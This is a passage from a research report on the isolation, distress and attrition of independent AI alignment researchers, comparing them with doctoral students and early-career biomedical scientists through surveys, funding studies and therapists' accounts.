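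These accounts can't show how common either experience is. The trial was short enough to fall entirely within the early good period, and the second month might have gone better even without the desk. MATS asked about careers, not wellbeing, and fewer than half of its alumni replied. But together with the interviews in the 2020 review, the accounts suggest four mechanisms by which isolation might do harm, none of which anyone has tested in alignment researchers.

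Errors last longer when researchers work alone. In a research group, a colleague may ask in the second week whether a simpler explanation would fit the results. An independent researcher with a six-month grant may not hear that question until a draft goes out in the fifth month, when it is too late to start again and the next application is due. Making every decision alone can also be a burden. *Loneliness in the workplace*, a systematic review, describes family doctors who valued their independence but still felt isolated when making decisions.

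Another independent alignment researcher dealt with isolation by inventing an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider, and writing up meetings between them, sometimes with GPT-4 playing the parts. Today's language models are much better critics than GPT-4, so researchers who use them probably catch technical mistakes sooner. But researchers still have to think to ask, and people rarely ask about assumptions they haven't noticed.

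Most research goes slowly and much of it fails, but someone working alone mainly sees other people's finished papers, and so has little sense of what normal progress looks like. A review by Hazell and colleagues describes students who measured themselves against an imagined ideal student and took each setback as proof that they were inferior. Discouragement led to procrastination, which put them further behind. One study in the review linked uncertainty about progress to poorer mental health, and some students found explicit milestones helpful.

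Researchers can feel isolated even when they have peers nearby. Some students in the review saw their peers mainly as competitors for money and jobs, and did not feel safe admitting that they were stuck. Alignment researchers who apply to the same few funders could easily feel the same way.

**An independent researcher can stop working, or stop seeing people, for weeks before anyone has a reason to ask.** An employee who stops coming to work will usually get a message within days, and during a fellowship a research manager would probably notice at the next weekly meeting. In the 2020 review, one student felt deserted for about two years, then took over an empty desk in the department and began to see colleagues and the supervisor more often. Others relied on a close friend who could tell when something was wrong.

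A funder that reads progress reports may not spot the problem either. Hazell and colleagues found almost no correlation between students' stress and their academic performance (−0.07), so a researcher could produce good work while highly stressed.

Researchers who work alone have no colleagues leaving at six to mark the end of the day, and they have to decide for themselves whether to take a holiday. The researcher on the two-month trial warned about feeling guilty over days off and worrying about wasting charitable money. One doctoral student in the review said, "Say there are sixteen waking hours in a day. I should be working seventeen."

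This mechanism has the best quantitative support. In the Flemish survey, conflict between work and family life was the strongest predictor of distress, ahead of job demands and well ahead of job control. Students with children had lower odds of being at risk, perhaps because children make their parents take breaks from work. Healthier students may also be more likely to have children.

### When everyone nearby works on AI safety

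An obvious response to isolation is to move to a hub. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people in AI safety can share an office, a house and most of their friends with others in the field. This can be a great relief to someone who has spent a year explaining their work to puzzled relatives.

Working among other researchers also has drawbacks. A participant in a summer 2026 residency at Constellation's shared office described a fair amount of burnout among the residents. People talked about AI over lunch and at evening events, and went home to housemates who worked on AI. One resident had arrived with good connections and plans for a major life change to work in the field, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. Workload alone did not seem to explain this burnout, because the resident already had trouble separating work from the rest of life.

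This is one participant's impression of one intense programme, and they were mostly glad to have been there. Some residents also felt isolated, even in a building full of colleagues. A friendly colleague may still be the wrong person to tell about a failing project, because in a small field that colleague may later be asked for a reference.

Colleagues at a hub can catch errors, show what ordinary progress looks like and notice when someone is absent. They are much less help with stopping work at the end of the day, and may make it harder. Hazell and colleagues found that students benefited from roles and friendships outside their research, partly because outsiders could tell them when the norms in their research environment were unhealthy. People who move across the world for a fellowship leave many of those friendships behind.

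A researcher alone in a small town and one in a Berkeley group house may both be struggling, but more time with AI safety people would probably help only the first. The desk in a local office may have worked so well because it provided company during the day and left evenings free.

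## Why do doctoral students and early-career scientists leave research?

The things that make researchers unhappy don't necessarily make them leave, since unhappy researchers often stay and happy ones leave for better jobs. Alignment programmes have counted how many of their alumni remain in the field, but the best evidence on why people leave research comes from studies of doctoral students and young biomedical scientists.

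### How many doctoral students finish?

*Ph.D. Completion and Attrition* (Sowell, 2008) reports results from the PhD Completion Project for 12,135 students who started between 1992 and 1995. Ten years after entry, 57% had finished, 31% had left their programme and 12% were still enrolled. The project, run by the Council of Graduate Schools, an association of North American universities, is usually the source of the often-repeated claim that half of all doctoral students drop out.

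Statistics Solutions' *Almost 50% of all Doctoral Students Don’t Graduate*, a page from a dissertation consultancy, assumes that the 43.4% of students who had not finished after ten years never would. But some of those still enrolled probably finished later. Depending on how many did, between 31% and 43% of all the students who started eventually left without a doctorate.

These students also started more than thirty years ago, at universities that had applied to join the project. Sowell, Zhang and colleagues (2008) warn in *Ph.D. Completion and Attrition* that the sample does not represent all American doctoral programmes and leans towards universities committed to raising completion. These universities might have had higher completion rates than average, or lower ones that they wanted to raise.

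Completion rates also differed by subject. After ten years, 64% of engineering students and 49% of humanities students had finished. Individual disciplines varied more, with rates of 78% in civil engineering, 51% in mathematics and 41% in computer science, the last two being the closest to alignment research. The claim that half drop out may have been roughly right for computer science students in the 1990s, though some of those who hadn't finished after ten years were still enrolled.

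A completion rate means little without a starting group and a time limit. The National Research Council's *The Path to the Ph.D* (1996) recommends following students who began at the same time and later counting how many had finished or left. In Canada, 36% of students who began a doctorate in 2011/12 had graduated after five years, 52% after six and 72% after ten, according to Statistics Canada's *The doctoral degree experience in Canada* (2025). The ten-year rate was 79% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, a category that includes computing.

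Other countries have similar rates. In Norway, 78% of about 19,000 students admitted between 2005 and 2015 had completed by the end of 2021, six to sixteen years after admission, Research Professional News reports. England's funding council projected that 72.9% of the 11,625 British and EU students who began full-time doctorates in 2010–11 would get a degree within seven years, according to Times Higher Education's *PhD completion rates, 2013* (2013). The periods differ, but in all three countries roughly a quarter of entrants had no doctorate by the end of the period measured, though some of them may still finish.

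People who take a break can also be mistaken for people who have left. In Canada, 88% of doctoral students who took one year off graduated within ten years, compared with 28% of those who took three. The first figure is inflated, because a student whose break lasted one year had presumably come back. Still, a count of exits from a field made a few months after a grant ends will include some people who are only taking a break.

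### When students leave, and why

In the American project, 6% of entrants had left their programme after one year, 14% after two and 20% after three. Departures then slowed, and the total reached 31% after ten years, so about two-thirds of the students who left did so within the first three. The timing helps in judging the common explanations, because they predict exits at different times.

The best-known explanation, from the sociologist Vincent Tinto, is that students leave when they don't become integrated into the academic and social life around them. Tinto first developed the theory for undergraduates and later extended it to doctoral students, for whom the department matters more than the university. In *Leaving the Ivory Tower* (2001), Barbara Lovitts compared people at two American universities who had finished a doctorate with people who had left. The two groups had done about equally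 well as undergraduates, so lack of ability was a poor explanation for leaving. Lovitts blamed departments that told students little about how the doctorate worked and gave them few chances to take part in professional life. Students who left tended to go quietly and blame themselves, so the departments learned little from their leaving.

The theory fits the early exits well, and it also fits independent researchers, who have no department to become part of. But Lovitts asked people to explain their departure years later, after they had had time to settle on an explanation. Cause and effect can also run the other way, because a student who has already decided to leave has little reason to attend seminars.

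Poor supervision is harder to assess as a reason for leaving. When the Council of Graduate Schools surveyed 1,406 people who had completed doctorates at 18 universities, they most often credited financial support, mentoring and family support for helping them finish. Peers and the social environment ranked lower. But the survey didn't include students who left, and they may have had equally good mentors. In Britain, *Postgraduate Research Experience Survey 2025* (Neves, 2026) found that doctoral researchers rated their supervision highly, while research culture and community scored lower than the other main topics, as they do every year. If poor supervision and weak community both drive people out, weak community is probably the more common problem, at least in Britain.

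Poor mental health must cause some students to leave, but the timing suggests that illness brought on by the doctorate does not explain most exits. In the Swedish records, the effect of doctoral study on depression was close to zero in the first year and largest in the fifth. Four-fifths of the American students who left had done so by the end of the fifth year. The comparison mixes two countries, and students who arrived depressed could still leave early. A failing project could also cause both the depression and the departure, in which case treating the depression might not change the decision to leave.

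Students may also leave because they get better job offers. In the American project, 31% of mathematics and physical science students who started in 1992 left within four years, against 18.5% in the humanities. Inside Higher Ed reported a debate over whether this was because scientists and engineers can get well-paid jobs after a few years of graduate school. The explanation is plausible, especially for computer scientists, but later figures don't fit it well. Among mathematics and physical science students who started in 1998, whose first years covered the height of the internet boom, the share who left within four years fell to 25%. It should have risen if outside jobs were the main cause.

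Sowell's comparison of American and international students further supports the explanation. In mathematics and physical sciences, 68% of international students finished within ten years, compared with 51% of domestic students. A student on a visa often can't take an outside job without leaving the country, so fewer offers are worth considering. Universities may also have admitted stronger candidates from abroad, which would produce the same gap.

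Finally, some students discover that they don't like research or aren't good at it. People can usually learn this only by trying, which would explain why exits were frequent at first and then became rare. Many American students start a doctorate straight after a bachelor's degree and can leave with a master's, so the first two years also work as a trial. But poorly integrated students would leave early too, so we can't distinguish the two groups by counting exits by year.

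### Narrowly missing an early grant

All of these explanations except money rely on comparing people who differ in many ways. The effect of money can be studied by comparing nearly identical researchers, because funders sometimes fund one and not the other.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) studied such a case in *Early-career setback and future career impact*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, awards a grant called the R01, which averaged $1.3 million over five years in their sample. A biomedical scientist generally needs one to run an independent laboratory. Reviewers score each application, and the NIH mostly funds those that score better than a cut-off. Applicants just either side of the cut-off have proposals of almost the same quality, so which of them wins is largely luck.

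Wang and colleagues used data on every R01 application from 1990 to 2005 and selected scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. They compared applicants who narrowly missed funding ("near misses") with those who narrowly won it ("near wins"). Before the decision, the two groups did not differ detectably in any measured characteristic.

The agency does not follow the cut-off perfectly. If officials funded the most promising applicants below the line, the funded group would be better for reasons unrelated to the money. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran a fuzzy regression discontinuity, an analysis based on which side of the line each score fell on, whatever the agency then decided, while adjusting for the score itself.

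By this estimate, a near miss raised the chance of permanently leaving the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points, or about one extra departure for every eight near misses. Leaving here means never again applying for or receiving an NIH grant. These scientists had already spent years in training and had a research record. Some who left the system presumably continued research with other funders, in industry or abroad, so the effect on leaving research altogether is probably smaller.

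Over the next ten years, the near misses who stayed published about as many papers as near winners, although they received $270,000 less NIH money per person in the first five. In those first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for near winners.

Screening may explain why the near misses did better than the near winners. If a rejection drives out less able or less determined researchers, those who remain will look better on average even if the experience taught them nothing. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the near winners with the worst records of highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share. This gave the remaining near winners the largest possible advantage, but the near misses still came out ahead. Wang and colleagues conclude that failure itself probably improved the work of those who persisted,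 perhaps by making them try harder, though none of the mechanisms they could measure explained the improvement.

This second result deserves less confidence than the first. The regression discontinuity estimates for later citations are barely statistically significant (p = 0.041 and 0.046), and citations are a rough measure of research quality. Wang and colleagues also warn against putting obstacles in the way of junior scientists, since a setback can benefit only those who stay in research. For a funder, the extra departures are a definite loss, while the improvement among those who stay may not carry over to other fields.

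The study also can't separate the effect of losing the money from the effect of being rejected. A near miss leaves a scientist with no grant and with evidence, mostly misleading, that their work isn't good enough, and either could make them quit.

### When the money is only late

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of funding. It covers laboratories that renewed an R01 grant. These grants usually run for four or five years, and the next payment after a renewal can come late, for example because Congress has not passed a budget. More than a fifth of the renewed grants had a funding gap of over 30 days, and half of these gaps lasted 88 days or longer.

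Every laboratory in the study eventually received its funding, so the analysis compares late funding with funding that arrived on time. Tham and colleagues linked university payrolls to American tax records and followed staff for five years after the old grant expired. Like the Swedish studies of doctoral students, they used difference-in-differences, with staff whose funding continued as the control group. The two groups' careers had followed parallel trends before the old grants expired.

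Some of the interrupted laboratories were initially rejected and had to revise and resubmit, so delay could still be related to quality. But the main results held when Tham and colleagues adjusted for the number of resubmissions, and the interrupted laboratories had, if anything, published more than the others.

In laboratories with a single R01, a funding gap raised the probability that a staff member was no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points. This was on top of an increase of about 8 points that occurred even with continuous funding, from 4.2% just before the grant expired to 12.3% five years later.

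The increase was 6.1 points among doctoral students and postdocs but only 0.3 points among faculty, many of whom have permanent contracts. The estimate for students and postdocs comes from about 1,300 people, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11 points. In laboratories with several R01s, a funding gap in one had no detectable effect on anyone's employment. The head of the laboratory could pay salaries from another grant until the money came.

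About half of the people whom a gap pushed out of American employment seem to have left the country, since they did not appear in the 2020 census. Among students and postdocs, the share was 70%. Nearly all of the students and postdocs whom a gap pushed out were also not publishing, which suggests that most had stopped doing research. But the publication data cover only biomedical papers, so a biologist who had moved into machine learning would look inactive.

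Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, probably because nobody knows at the start how long a gap will last. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who started looking for work because the funding was uncertain, and who had already taken another job by the time the money arrived. Staff may also leave because a gap seems likely, even if the money then arrives on time. The study misses those departures, so it probably understates the total harm from unstable funding.

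Even so, late payments account for only about 5% of the people in the sample who were no longer working in the United States. Paying on time would help some researchers a great deal but would not prevent most departures.

An independent alignment researcher is like a laboratory with one grant and no university support. Someone who misses a quarterly funding round by a week could easily wait three months for the next, about as long as the typical gap in this study. Most alignment researchers can also find other well-paid work faster than a biology postdoc can, which makes a funding gap less painful but may make them more likely to leave research when one occurs.

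### What mathematicians expect from AI

People also leave because they expect research careers to get worse. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 mathematicians at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, in September and early October 2026. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

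This measures expectations, and only roughly, because someone whose estimate fell from 90% to 85% gave the same answer as someone who had decided to quit. The survey spread through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues describe it as an informal temperature check, not rigorous data collection. Almost everyone replied before October 6, when OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to more than 700 open problems, so the mood may have changed again since then.

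The written comments describe two reasons for leaving. Some respondents expected fewer jobs. One imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and a $40,000-a-year postdoc. Others were less sure they would still want the job. One enjoyed the "maximum AI" version of mathematics less than their usual work and might prefer to leave. This respondent expected to be slightly less employable as a result, and would rather not compete by using AI tools heavily even if they could. Theories of dropout usually treat poor fit as something students discover about themselves, but these students had chosen work that suited them before it changed.

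Nobody yet knows how many of them will leave. One respondent planned to ignore the problem for now but be ready to change careers later. Another was considering leaving mathematics for AI safety, which would benefit alignment research.

### Which exits waste talent?

An exit wastes talent when someone who would have done valuable research leaves for a reason unrelated to the value of the work, such as a late payment. But a retention rate also counts it as a loss when someone finds that research doesn't suit them and moves to something they do better. Doctoral programmes that try to raise completion rates have the same problem, since they can succeed partly by keeping students who should have left.

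Tham and colleagues found signs that funding gaps were wasteful. People who kept working in the United States after a gap earned about 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. If the gaps had led unsuited people to better careers, earnings should have gone up. Those who kept working in the country were also more likely to start a new job at another university, but no more likely to start one in industry. Those who stopped working in the country mostly stopped publishing.

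Attrition among the near misses also looks wasteful. Before the decision, the near misses who stayed had looked much like the near winners who stayed, so the rejections don't seem to have removed people with visibly weaker records. However, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people with doctorates who leave science are disproportionately likely to work for large, high-wage employers, so leaving need not be bad for them, even if science loses out.

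According to UKRI's *Postgraduate Research Student Career Development in the UK* (2026), most British doctoral graduates go on to careers outside academia, though universities still tend to call these careers "alternative". Many of these jobs involve research, as in alignment, where companies and nonprofits do much of the work.

Most researchers who leave do so for more than one reason. Someone who has doubted for months whether independent work suits them may finally take a software job because a grant decision is late. A programme can sort such cases by asking people whether they would still have left if the next year's funding had been certain. Those who say yes have probably made a good decision, even if the funder is sorry to lose them. The answers are only guesses about a hypothetical, but a programme learns more from them than from departures alone.

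The National Academies encouraged research on attrition from doctoral programmes so that students who leave "do so by design and not through inattention." Someone testing a career in alignment loses little by deciding to leave after a ten-week fellowship, but far more by reaching that decision after three years of consecutive grants. About a third of the American doctoral students who left their programmes had stayed for at least three years.

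## How distressed are people who work on AI risk, and is the subject itself to blame?

Unlike most doctoral students and young biologists, many alignment researchers believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction, and that too few people are trying to prevent it. That belief might wear them down, or it might give their work more meaning than most jobs have. Many of them also have short contracts and frequent rejections, so the effect of the belief is hard to isolate.

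### The 2026 survey

The most recent figures come from a 2026 survey by Clearer Thinking, a website founded by Spencer Greenberg that offers psychological tools. Greenberg discussed the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers tackling global problems. The number of people who answered each question varied from about 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

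Respondents chose the psychological difficulties they faced from a list, and the median respondent chose six. The most common was trouble switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter feelings (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer reported loneliness or isolation (32%), depression or hopelessness (29%), relationship difficulties (28%) or fear of death (22%). About half (52%) said these difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

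However, Greenberg said that very few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder such as major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. This is probably the most surprising result, because around a fifth of doctoral students typically score above a screening cut-off in surveys. "Very few" is imprecise, but the survey's recruitment method should, if anything, have attracted people who were struggling.

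Clearer Thinking recruited through an open call on the EA Forum, the main online forum of the effective altruism movement. It advertised the survey as being about the psychological challenges of working on high-impact problems, which gave people with such challenges more reason to take part. If people who had considered cutting back or leaving were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 29% instead of 45%. Exhausted people may also have ignored the call, which would bias the figure downward. Rodriguez's written summary of the episode (2026) gives a total of about 80 respondents. Even a random sample of that size could be off by about eleven percentage points in either direction.

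The respondents were also a mixed group. The call listed climate change, animal welfare, global health and nuclear safety alongside AI, and it was open to people who had stopped working on such problems. The results Greenberg discussed did not separate out independent researchers, so the 32% for loneliness combines people who work alone with people who work in offices. The rate among independent researchers could easily be much higher.

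### Is it the subject or the job?

A 2026 post on the EA Forum used these figures to argue that mental health was a big problem in AI safety. Commenters disagreed about the cause. Some blamed the subject, including one who wrote that people underestimate the impact of working with catastrophic risks and compared that impact to the vicarious trauma that can affect people who help victims.

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* makes the more specific claim that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope, because people are working on something they don't expect to succeed and think they will die if it doesn't. The survey does not fit this very well, since twice as many respondents reported burnout as reported depression or hopelessness. Even if everyone who reported depression or hopelessness was also burned out, about half of the burned-out respondents did not report it. Some of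 them may have lost hope without recognising it, but "usually" looks too strong.

Bene, another commenter, thought that more ordinary causes, such as long hours, weak boundaries between work and home, status competition, perfectionism and uncertain careers, could explain much of the distress. Bene also pointed out that people in AI safety have a motive to blame the subject instead, since it is flattering to think they suffer because their work is so important. That is a good reason to be suspicious of this explanation, though it could still be true.

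People had argued before that such distress has ordinary causes. *If you find EA conferences emotionally difficult, you're not alone* (Amber, 2023) described painful reactions to effective altruism conferences. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that such reactions are very common among young people at conferences in any scientific field. He had seen the same imposter feelings, and the same sense that a career was at stake, in fields from machine learning to primatology.

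A commenter replied to Bene that academia has bad pay, too many people with doctorates and no job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If distress is at least as common in a field without those problems, something else must be causing it, and the subject is the obvious candidate.

Bene answered that much of the workforce does have those problems. Most fellowships last only a few months, and fellows have to apply again after each one. Among 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another such fellowship at some point. Postdoc positions are insecure too, but their funding usually lasts for years. Bene conceded that some AI safety fellowships pay well, and argued that the field resembles academia more in its job insecurity than in its pay.

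Bene is right, because a well-funded field can still fund people six months at a time, and the size of its budget is little comfort to someone with two months of funding left. But this reply only removes an argument for blaming the subject. It doesn't show that job insecurity causes the distress, because nobody has compared people on temporary and permanent contracts within AI safety.

Salaried staff can struggle too. In September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken leave because of psychological difficulties, according to a Korean press account, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (이, 2026). These people had an employer and colleagues, so the problems of grant funding can't explain their distress. But in Mental Health UK's *The Burnout Report 2024* (2024), 20% of British workers said they had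 needed time off in the past year because stress or pressure had harmed their mental health. At that rate, an employer with 100 staff would have about 20 cases a year, so "several" at the institute is not evidence of an unusual problem.

### How good is the comparison with academia?

Bene posted a table comparing the survey's results with figures from academia, to show that distress in AI safety was not unusual. GPT had found the academic figures, and most of them measure something different from the survey question they are compared with.

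| Difficulty | 2026 survey | Academic figure | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% have trouble switching off | 78% of doctoral students rank work–life balance among their top five concerns | Even a contented student has five top concerns |
| Imposter feelings | 60% report them | 42% of 302 Australian doctoral students have frequent imposter thoughts | Any experience against frequent experience |
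| Anxiety | 54% report anxiety or worry | 39% of postdocs report symptoms of an anxiety disorder; 17% of doctoral students have clinically significant symptoms | Worry against symptoms of a disorder |
| Depression | 29% report depression or hopelessness | 26.5% of postdocs report symptoms of a depressive disorder; 24% of doctoral students have clinically significant symptoms | One answer for two feelings against a set of symptoms |
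| Loneliness | 32% report loneliness or isolation | 24% of 222 Berlin doctoral researchers are severely or very severely lonely | Any loneliness against severe loneliness, during the pandemic |
| Leaving | 45% have considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs have considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns | Cutting back is a smaller step than leaving |

People working on global problems look worse off in the rows on imposter feelings, anxiety and loneliness, but they also answered a looser question. The gap could disappear or reverse if both groups answered the same question. The row on switching off isn't a reliable comparison either, because a ranking of concerns doesn't measure how severe they are.

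The last row is the most useful because both questions concern strain that makes people think about leaving, and the postdocs' figure comes from an international survey of 7,600 people. The 45% includes people who only considered cutting back, so the share who considered leaving is presumably lower. Unhappy people may have been more likely to answer either survey, so the comparison doesn't show that postdocs are worse off, but it also doesn't support the idea that people who work on global risks are unusually close to quitting.

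The table therefore supports a narrower version of Bene's argument. Academics who don't expect a catastrophe report many of the same complaints, so high rates in AI safety aren't enough to show that the subject is to blame. Other office workers report them too. FM magazine's *No end in sight* covers a survey of 1,500 British white-collar workers who also struggled to disconnect from work. Mental Health UK found that nine in ten British adults had experienced high or extreme stress in the past year, a larger share than the 54% for anxiety or worry.

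### What therapists hear

Therapists who treat people in this field describe some concerns that chemists, for example, would rarely raise. These reports are clinical impressions from therapists who see only people who seek help, may remember striking cases best, and have no control group.

In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (2023), the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov illustrates six patterns with short cases. An engineer at an anti-ageing startup quits, believing that advanced AI will either kill everyone or cure ageing anyway, and wonders whether flossing is worthwhile. An anxious woman can't tell whether the world has one year left or five. A researcher feels alienated from a family that is only mildly curious about the topic. A student works constantly and burns out. A graduate is intimidated by how talented everyone seems, gets rejected by every organisation and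 reluctantly takes a job outside the field. A computer scientist begins to doubt the risk because so many experts dismiss it.

Only the engineer's and the anxious woman's problems clearly depend on beliefs about AI. The student's and the graduate's problems could arise in almost any competitive profession, and anyone with an unpopular cause might recognise those of the other two. When a reader asked whether the problems were specific to AI safety, Ivanov replied that they were not unique, but came up far more often with these clients than with others. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of people who choose a therapist known for writing about AI.

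Luisa Rodriguez, who hosted the podcast episode with Greenberg, also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. She said on 80,000 Hours that some of their patients feel a kind of high when they first discover the problem, then settle into a constant, low-level state of emergency. They check the news compulsively and feel they can't slow down. After some years, many alternate between working as hard as they can and collapsing.

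The therapists' patients also struggle with ordinary decisions, such as whether to have children or save for retirement, because some choices would make it harder to work effectively on these problems. Uncertainty about how large the risks are and how soon they might arrive makes the decisions harder. Some have grown apart from close friends over whether it is acceptable to work at an AI company, since each side may think the other is making a catastrophe more likely. These concerns seem to come at least partly from the subject, since even a stressful chemistry doctorate rarely leaves anyone unsure how many years to plan for.

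Some of the distress seems to come from moral ambition more generally. 80,000 Hours' *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges*, an earlier interview with a therapist, covers perfectionism, burnout and the feeling that morality demands almost everything one has. It is meant for anyone trying to have a big impact, including people who never think about AI. In the 2026 survey, one respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough" because the world's needs are effectively unlimited. The doctoral student who felt guilty for not working a seventeenth hour had come to feel the same way without the world's needs as a reason.

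The subject can also make it harder to get help, whatever caused the distress. In *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers*, a clinician's appeal, Ramaiz (2026) says people in AI probably spend their first few therapy sessions explaining their job. Ramaiz plans free online training for therapists in January 2027. Some therapists also treat the fear itself as irrational. The anxious woman in Ivanov's account had a therapist who did this, and it made her more anxious. Greenberg thinks a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, weighing the evidence for and against a worry, is unhelpful for people who have already studied the evidence and still find it alarming.

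A coach who works with people in the field describes the same difficulty in *knowing too much alone* (2026) and compares their distress to "pre-traumatic stress", or distress about an expected future. Researchers first studied it in soldiers awaiting deployment and later applied the idea to climate scientists. The coach, who acknowledges a professional interest in the problem, knows of no such study in AI safety, so the comparison is only an analogy for now.

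### When high stakes meet ordinary pressure

The two causes could make each other worse, though they are often presented as rival explanations. *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* (2022) attributes much of the burnout in the field to constant hints that a person isn't good enough and never could be. One commenter recalled that a senior figure told them in 2015 that they probably weren't smart enough for alignment, then took it back two years later.

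People in other competitive fields hear similar things, but another commenter described the effect on someone who also believes that the world will burn unless somebody acts. Resting or giving up feels like a betrayal, even though the person has also heard that their efforts are probably useless. In most fields, not being good enough is a disappointment, but someone who believes the stakes are this high may feel that other people will die because of it.

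This account matches the survey better than either explanation does alone. Trouble switching off, imposter feelings and guilt ranked near the top of the list, while fear of death ranked at the bottom, and only about 9% of respondents mentioned it in their own words. This is partly because the sample included people who work on animal welfare, who have less reason to mention extinction. Still, respondents seemed to suffer more from the demands they thought the catastrophe placed on them than from dread of it. If so, better feedback or a proper holiday could help researchers even if their views on AI stayed the same.

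Rodriguez reports that respondents sometimes became less anxious once they had started concrete work on the problem. A couple objected that the question about the work's effect on their mental health had no option for improvement. Someone who already believes in the danger would still believe in it in another job, so the work's effect is best judged by comparing people who do it with equally worried people who do something else. However, people whose mental health worsened because of the work may have left and missed the survey, so these reports can't show how the work affects a typical newcomer.

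### What the doctoral evidence predicts for independents

The survey did not separate out independent researchers, so the most practical way to estimate their wellbeing is to compare their situation with that of a doctoral student of similar age and ability in a related subject.

Pay gives independent researchers a slight advantage over doctoral students. The Long-Term Future Fund's rule of thumb of roughly 70% of an industry salary is far more than most doctoral stipends, although insurance and taxes use up some of the difference. But most Swedish doctoral students had employment contracts and social insurance, and their use of psychiatric medication still rose. Better pay may relieve money worries without doing much to reduce the other stresses of research, so confidence that it improves overall wellbeing should be low.

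Short grants, by contrast, probably make wellbeing worse on balance. Confidence in this is moderate for people who need several in a row and much lower for someone trying a single one. Doctoral funding usually lasts for years, while an independent researcher may need a new grant every six months. The American study of late grants measured employment rather than mental health, and the Swedish grant holders, who had no higher risk, still had a university place, so neither establishes how much harm this does. Short grants do have one advantage, since a researcher who is miserable can stop after six months without abandoning a degree.

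Having no supervisor is probably harmful too, as both the 2020 review of doctoral students and the Flemish survey suggest. However, independent researchers avoid the bad supervisors who make some doctoral students miserable. Those who arrange regular calls with an experienced researcher may also lose little by not having a supervisor, so confidence in this prediction should be moderate for people without an adviser and low for the rest.

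The clearest prediction is that an independent researcher who works alone will probably fare worse than a student who belongs to a department. The direction of this difference is fairly certain, but its size is unknown, and an office could remove much of it. Of the risk factors that independents are especially likely to face, isolation had the most consistent support. Sapien Labs, which studies mental health in the general workforce, found that relationships at work mattered about twice as much for wellbeing as workload and flexibility did. It also found that the type of work mattered less than the culture around it. This is mild evidence against blaming the subject, although probably few of those workers had jobs that involved thinking about extinction.

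Research on doctoral students provides almost no evidence about how the stakes of AI risk affect people who work on it, because few students think their thesis bears on human survival. Therapists' reports suggest that the stakes harm some people, while the survey comments suggest that others feel better because they are doing something about the risk. It isn't clear whether the average effect is good or bad.

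Self-selection affects how distressed independents are, but not necessarily how much the work harms them. Worriers may be more likely to take warnings about AI seriously, and in Britain people with poorer mental health were more likely to become self-employed. makataomu (2026), in *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, describes trying to enter AI safety from a region with few contacts in the field, after many years of depressive feelings that were often mistaken for a lack of discipline. But funders and fellowships select people who can finish applications and pass interviews, which is hard while seriously depressed. In Sweden, selection explained little of the mental health gap between doctoral students and other graduates, but this may not hold for independents, since the Swedish students did not choose a doctorate out of fear of a catastrophe. Independents probably start out somewhat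 more distressed than doctoral students, though confidence in this is low.

The doctoral evidence suggests, at odds of perhaps two to one, that an independent researcher on successive short grants will have somewhat worse wellbeing than a comparable doctoral student. The main reason is that a lack of peers and short funding seem to matter more than higher pay. The size of the difference is mostly guesswork. A Swedish doctorate caused about one extra case of depression per hundred students in an average year, so even if independent work were twice as harmful, the great majority of independent researchers would not become depressed because of it.

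The prediction is weakest for the first year, when the Swedish effect was close to zero and newly self-employed people tend to feel better than they did before. It may not hold at all for someone who works among friendly colleagues and has a regular adviser and two years of guaranteed funding. Such a person still has most of what protects a doctoral student and is probably better paid.

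## How many alignment researchers leave the field?

Fellowship programmes tend to report that 75% to 80% of their alumni still work in AI safety, which would mean that 20% to 25% do not. The real share outside the field could easily be higher, because people who leave are often the hardest to find. The table shows the four main figures, three from MATS and one from a collection of online profiles. None covers independent researchers separately.

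| Figure | Date | People counted | What counted as staying | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey | Early to mid 2024 | 72 of about 156 alumni | Working or interning on alignment or control, or doing alignment research independently | 78% |
| MATS call for applications | 2025 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | Working on AI safety or security | 80% |
| MATS call for applications | August 2026 | Alumni who finished before 2026 | Working in AI safety or security | 75% |
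| Online profiles from nine fellowships | 2025 | 647 alumni and current fellows | One person's judgement, with no fixed definition | About 80% |

### What the 2024 survey can show

The 2024 survey is the oldest of the four, but the only one with a known response rate. It covered the first four MATS programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 alumni who answered, 49% were working or interning on alignment or AI control (ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned). Another 29%, or about 21 people, were doing alignment research independently.

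The response rate was 46%, so about 156 alumni were eligible and about 84 did not answer. Around 56 of the respondents were still in alignment. The true retention rate was therefore between 36% (56 of 156), if none of the 84 were still in alignment, and 90% (140 of 156), if all of them were.

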